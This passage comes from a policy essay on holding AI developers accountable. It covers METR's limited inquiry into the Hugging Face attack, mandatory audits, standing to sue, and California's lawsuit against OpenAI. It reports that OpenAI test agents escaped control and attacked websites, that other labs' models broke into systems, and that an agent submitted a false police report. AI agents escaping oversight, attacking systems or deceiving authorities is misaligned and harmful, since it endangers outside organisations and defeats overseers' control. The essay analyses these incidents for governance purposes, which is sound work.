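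None of the inquiry's seven questions covers what OpenAI's managers knew, why they restarted the tests, or what they told the SSC. The inquiry therefore explains the agents' conduct in great detail but can't show whether commercial pressure affected the people in charge of them. Those facts about the managers would help settle whether OpenAI broke its mission-only rule.

OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR says that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its findings. Still, an investigator that depends on companies for future invitations has a reason to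 soften its criticism, even if they don't pay it.

An official investigator could open an inquiry without the company's invitation. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, chooses its own questions and can demand records from an airline. Its recommendations aren't binding, but an airline can't limit the inquiry to how the aircraft behaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a more modest proposal from METR, under which companies would log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to outside researchers.

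### Making audits compulsory

OpenAI has asked for some of this to become law. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 September that the company wanted national testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations before a model's release. Five days later, OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require audits of the largest developers' models. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

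The request is partly self-interested, since a law would impose the same burdens on OpenAI's rivals. That is also a good reason for outsiders to want such a law, because a company that submits to a slow and thorough audit would lose less ground to competitors if they faced the same audit. A legal duty would also go well beyond OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which leaves outside input optional.

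The state could license private auditors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. But if developers could choose among the certifiers, they would have a strong incentive to pick a lenient one. State certification did not stop Gujarat's auditors from filing false reports.

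Financial auditing has a stronger version of licensing. After accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave a nonprofit overseer the power to investigate and fine auditors and to decide which of them may audit American public companies. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but this did not become law. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors. An AI law could go further by letting the overseer assign evaluators and set their fees. This would be easier to arrange now than after a large industry had grown up around the present system.

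### Secrecy, scarce experts and false assurance

Developers need to keep their training methods secret as well as any unrepaired security flaws, because a full account of the methods could help rivals move faster. Evaluators can also be careless or unlucky. METR, for example, disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

Giving a trusted reviewer private access is meant to solve this problem, but the public then has to take the reviewer's word. METR's assessment of Anthropic concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, a much broader right than the categories it announced in October would have allowed, perhaps because the work had begun in August. METR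 responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A committee of the British parliament wrote to Anthropic about the redactions, and on 4 December Anthropic refused to supply the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. A second reviewer, whom Anthropic had not chosen, could read the full version under the same duty of confidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. This would adapt Gujarat's repeat checks without revealing secrets to rivals.

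Expertise is harder to supply than money. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, and about fifteen interviews. That is enough to examine one question well, but far too little to monitor every internal test. Money is becoming less of an obstacle, since METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. But most people who understand frontier models have friends, former colleagues or job prospects at the companies that build them, and this will remain true for some time. Strict independence rules could therefore exclude many of the best evaluators, so it may be better to let some of them work under rules that require them to disclose these ties, while training others.

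Even a good review can mislead people who read only the headline. An older METR post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR was not claiming to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight". If a company advertises that outsiders have evaluated its model, customers may assume the outsiders approved it, and legislators may feel less need to act. Gyges suspects that Anthropic's scheme could serve to evade proper oversight.

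Abandoning voluntary reviews would not make a law more likely, and without them the public would not have learned of METR's disagreement about the early warning threshold. A rule about how companies describe these reviews would help more. It could require a developer that mentions an outside review when it releases a model to print a short statement by the reviewer beside the claim, including what the reviewer did not examine. For the Hugging Face inquiry, that statement would have had to include that the reviewer did not examine OpenAI's safeguards.

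## Who can enforce the mission: attorneys general, courts and shareholders

An outside reviewer can publish evidence that a developer has broken its promises, but it may take a court to make the developer keep them. Suing requires standing, the right to bring a particular claim. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to benefit billions of people, but hardly any of those people have standing to enforce that promise.

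| Who sues | What they have to show | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general supervising a charity | Its leaders misused its assets or departed from its purpose | Stop the conduct, restore the money, remove directors |
| Director or member of the charity | The same, plus a right under state law to sue on the charity's behalf | Much the same |
| Donor | The gift carried a condition the donor can enforce, and the charity broke it | Keep the condition or return the gift |
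| Shareholders in a public benefit corporation (PBC) | They own enough shares, and the directors failed to balance the required interests | Stop the decision, or make directors compensate the company |
| Injured person | The company unlawfully caused their loss | Compensation, and sometimes a change in conduct |
| Consumer regulator | The company's practices were unfair or deceptive | Stop the practices, repay money, pay penalties |

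Injured people and consumer regulators don't have to prove anything about the mission, which is a big advantage because most of the evidence about why a company made a decision is in the company's own files.

### Why the public usually cannot sue

American law leaves the enforcement of a charity's purpose mainly to the state attorney general. This protects charities from lawsuits by everyone they exist to benefit. Otherwise, anyone in the world could sue the OpenAI Foundation, and it would spend its money on lawyers. But if the attorney general does nothing, often nobody else can act.

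Courts sometimes make an exception for a small group with a special interest in the charity. In 1990 an appeals court in Washington, DC, let elderly widows sue over the closure of a home that a charity ran for people like them. It was easy to identify these women and what they would lose. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity rather than a small group, which makes it harder for any outsider to enforce.

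A charity's directors can sometimes sue. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a director who sues over the misuse of a charity keeps her standing even if the board declines to re-elect her. That rule would help a member of the Foundation's board who thought the others were neglecting safety. But the Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's Supreme Court refused in 2008 to let a director of an ordinary company sue on its behalf, partly because shareholders already could. A charity has no shareholders, so a Delaware court might let a charity's director sue.

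Donors traditionally lose control of a gift once they have made it. A foundation that had paid for scholarships in health-related subjects sued the University of Bridgeport, which had closed its nursing school. Connecticut's highest court dismissed the case in 1997 because the foundation had not kept a right to enforce the terms of its gift. A donor can keep that right by writing it into the gift agreement, and some states now give donors more rights than Connecticut did.

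### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In *Musk v. Altman*, he argued that these donations had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to use the money for nonprofit research to benefit humanity. He also argued that OpenAI's leaders had breached the trust by building a commercial business.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, calling it a "toss-up" whether the evidence would establish a trust. In January 2026 she let Musk's claim go to trial and rejected OpenAI's argument that he lacked standing because he had given some of his money through intermediaries. The ruling was fairly generous to donors, many of whom give this way.

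Elon Musk lost his $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in May. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued after the legal time limit, and the judge then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The verdict therefore didn't settle whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had broken it, and it didn't approve the 2025 restructuring. An appeal would have to overcome the finding about timing before any court considered those questions.

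The time limit is a particular problem when a company moves away from its mission gradually. OpenAI took investors' money through a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019 and removed the caps six years later. A donor who sues at the first such change may have little harm to show, but one who waits to see how far the changes go may miss the deadline. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring claims of this kind, so the state can wait longer than a donor.

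Musk also owned a competing AI company. A rival has the money to fight a long case and a strong motive to investigate, but it may prefer a remedy that weakens the defendant to one that protects the public.

### Shareholders and the 2% rule

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law limits who can enforce a PBC's duty to balance its shareholders' interests with other people's. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

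At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's listing, 2% of the company would be worth $30 billion. Because the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough to meet the threshold, or about one share in every 750,000. Twenty employees with $100,000 of stock each could meet it together, as could a small pension fund or 2,000 campaigners with $1,000 each.

OpenAI is not listed, so a shareholder needs the full 2% to sue. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, a 2% stake is worth $25 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft own enough, and perhaps a few of the largest investors do too. But the Foundation would mostly be suing its own directors, and Microsoft is unlikely to sue OpenAI for giving too little weight to outsiders' interests. A stock market listing would lower the threshold to $2 million of stock and let far more people sue.

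Shareholders who meet the threshold face harder obstacles. Someone suing on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so campaigners can't wait for an accident and then buy shares. Plaintiffs must also overcome the legal protection for informed and disinterested directors, which defeated the shareholders in the MPower case. Any damages go to the company, so if Anthropic's shareholders won a case about an attack on a hospital, the hospital would get none of the money.

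Shareholders may do more good by asking to inspect the board's records. Delaware allows this for a proper purpose, although it narrowed the right in 2025. Minutes that never mention people outside the company would be useful evidence that nobody had balanced their interests.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped design it, wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. The trustees may have to resist the commercial interests of these same parties, who have more reason to sue them for caring too little about profit than for caring too little about the public.

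### What the agreements give the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could already supervise OpenAI's nonprofit under charity law, but OpenAI disputed how far California's power went. In a May 2025 letter answering a petition against its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) listed contested legal questions that included the scope of the California attorney general's authority and whether Delaware law should govern OpenAI's internal affairs because the nonprofit is incorporated there. This dispute probably matters less now, because California can enforce promises that OpenAI made directly to it in an October 2025 agreement.

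California's agreement also entitles the state to 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, and to regular meetings with senior people from the company and the Foundation. The agreement provides a way to take disputes to court but specifies no penalties. California can hire outside experts at OpenAI's expense, according to the training company AI CERTs. The Delaware Department of Justice must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

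These powers can enforce some promises more easily than others. If OpenAI had failed to appoint a second director who served only on the Foundation's board, a judge could have ordered it to appoint one. The rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions would be much harder to enforce. The state would need to prove what the directors had considered, and even if it won, the court might only order them to follow a rule they already claimed to follow.

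No similar agreement covers Anthropic. It isn't a charity, so the attorneys general can't supervise its mission as they supervise the Foundation's. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but that remedy is too drastic for a failure such as releasing one model a month too early.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026, two months after its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after deliberately removing safeguards that it builds into its released models, and then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI made misleading assurances to the public that such tests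 ran under strict control and constant oversight.

The complaint also attributes the attack to commercial pressure, alleging a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. These are allegations, and OpenAI's internal messages may or may not support them.

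The case has two legal grounds. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Despite its name, the law doesn't require harm to a competitor. The state can win by showing that OpenAI's statements about its testing were likely to deceive people, even if nobody at the company meant to.

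The second ground is public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares. Blocking a road or polluting a river can be a public nuisance. OpenAI will probably reply that its agents attacked particular computers and didn't injure the whole community. The state argues that these agents endanger everything connected to the internet, including power grids and hospitals. This is a new use of the doctrine, and it's hard to predict whether the court will accept it.

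The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the case, argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". In effect, the state is asking the court to raise *s*, the share of the harm that the developer has to pay for.

According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), California wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, the surrender of gains from the conduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

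The penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts 80 losses of control, two defendants would owe $400,000, about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If it counts each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, they would owe $88 million, still less than a day of OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI's assurances about safe testing could cost it more than the attack if they were misleading, because a court may count each communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

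An injunction would probably protect outsiders better than any of these sums. A judge could require OpenAI to monitor every internal test of a model with dangerous cyber abilities and to let an independent expert check that it did. OpenAI couldn't rewrite this requirement when it became inconvenient, as it could a promise in one of its safety frameworks.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading laboratories had found in their own models. He also promised to keep working constructively with the attorney general on industry-wide standards (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

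Pusateri has a point about fairness, since Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. The comparison could also help OpenAI in court if its precautions were as good as other laboratories'. But if every leading laboratory knew that its agents might escape, the state will find it easier to argue that the attack was foreseeable.

### Why the state used general law

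Not For Private Gain's *November Update* records that in 2025 Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI". His office had a signed agreement about the kind of safety decisions that went wrong in July, but neither of his two legal grounds depends on it.

The simplest explanation is that general law requires less proof and offers stronger remedies. The state may have no evidence of what OpenAI's directors considered. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the state's complaint that OpenAI withheld details of incidents from state investigators. The state did not serve one subpoena until 30 September, less than seven weeks before it sued, so some of the missing documents might have arrived later. But the state could sue under the Unfair Competition Law without them.

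General law also applies to what the company does, whoever made the decision, while the agreements mostly concern who may decide and what reasons they may consider. If an engineer failed to switch on monitoring and no director heard about it, OpenAI could endanger the public without breaking the mission-only rule.

Bonta, who supervises the Foundation on the public's behalf, is now asking a court to fine it. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of money intended for charity, so it would make more sense for the company to pay.

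The agreements still matter for changes that consumer law doesn't cover. If the Foundation decided to give up its power to appoint OpenAI's directors before a stock market listing, it could do so without deceiving customers, and California's 21 days' notice would be more useful than the Unfair Competition Law. The agreements protect the structure fairly well, but when the structure fails to prevent harm, the state has to rely on other laws.

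### Other states, regulators and private plaintiffs

Any state can use its consumer protection law, with or without an agreement. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, apparently the first such case by a US state, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The suit concerns harm from ChatGPT, especially to children, and relies partly on public nuisance, as California's does. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

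The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. If that succeeds, it could affect executives' decisions more than a fine on the company would, since public benefit corporation law includes specific protections for directors' own money.

Other states are still investigating. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) describes an inquiry into advertising, user data and the treatment of minors, among other matters. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers after the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama issued its own subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). With so many states involved, OpenAI can't protect itself by staying on good terms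 with only two.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. The commission can act against practices likely to cause consumers substantial injury they can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. But it usually can't fine a company for a first violation.

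People who suffer a loss can sue for themselves. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes a case on behalf of users after hackers obtained their names, email addresses and locations. Non-users can also sue. Families in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, sued OpenAI over a mass shooting there, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Sued by Florida AG Over Alleged Exploitation of ChatGPT Users*.

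Such cases increase *s* whether or not the plaintiffs care about the company's mission. But a patient whose records an agent copied may never learn she has a claim.

In November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law to prevent harm. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and "must be stopped". Its examples include a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

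Standing could be the nonprofits' first obstacle. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court relaxed the rule somewhat in 2023, when it held that a doctors' association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to one of Aetna's policies. The nonprofits could argue that they too have spent staff time responding to AI companies' loss of control. If a court agrees, groups that already work on AI safety could become the closest thing the public has to its own enforcer. They could win orders against the companies, but not damages.

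### The limits of state enforcement

State lawyers have to be able to understand the companies they supervise. California's complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta to challenge a company with thousands of technical staff. States can hire outside help, as Delaware did when it brought in independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis to review OpenAI's restructuring, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. But a financial adviser hired for one transaction can't monitor safety decisions every week for years.

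States also compete for companies. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions Bonta won. Delaware earns a lot of money from incorporations, and one of its senators, Chris Coons, welcomed the deal partly because it strengthened the state's position in corporate governance (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). A state that has bargained to keep a company may hesitate to order a pause that would cost the company billions of dollars.

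California's lawsuit is good evidence against the strongest version of this worry, because Bonta sued a major local employer just over a year after negotiating to keep it in the state. But voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and a successor may have other priorities. Political ambition can also make an official more active, as it may have in the Hershey case, though usually on behalf of people who can vote for him.

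Enforcement is slow as well. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint says that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September and resumed it on 1 October. Training had been running again for more than six weeks when the state sued. A final judgment could take years, and by then the models it concerned would be out of date.

### A representative for the public

Giving a designated representative of the public standing to sue would make enforcement less dependent on two elected officials. California charity law already has a modest version of this, in which the attorney general can authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue over a charity's misconduct. But the attorney general is unlikely to authorise a case they don't want brought.

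A permanent representative wouldn't need to ask each time. The two attorneys general could appoint OpenAI's representative for a fixed term, with a budget paid by the company and access to the information it already gives the states in confidence. The representative could seek court orders but not damages, which would remove most of the temptation to sue for money.

OpenAI's missing mission report would be a suitable case for a representative. An attorney general with a large lawsuit to run may reasonably ignore a late report. A representative could write to OpenAI after one month and, after two months, ask a judge to set a deadline.

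The main objection is that she might sue too often, or use the threat of a lawsuit to impose her own views about how fast AI should advance. A court could screen her cases first and limit them to specific duties, such as publishing the report or giving notice of a change in the safety committee's powers. She could then do little about a careless decision that broke no specific duty. Letting her challenge any release she thought too dangerous would give one unelected person, and then a judge, much power over a question that neither might understand.

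Anthropic could appoint a representative without waiting for a state to do so. Its trust agreement already specifies who can enforce the trust. That list includes stockholders, and Anthropic could add someone with no shares in the company, such as a consumer group or a university.
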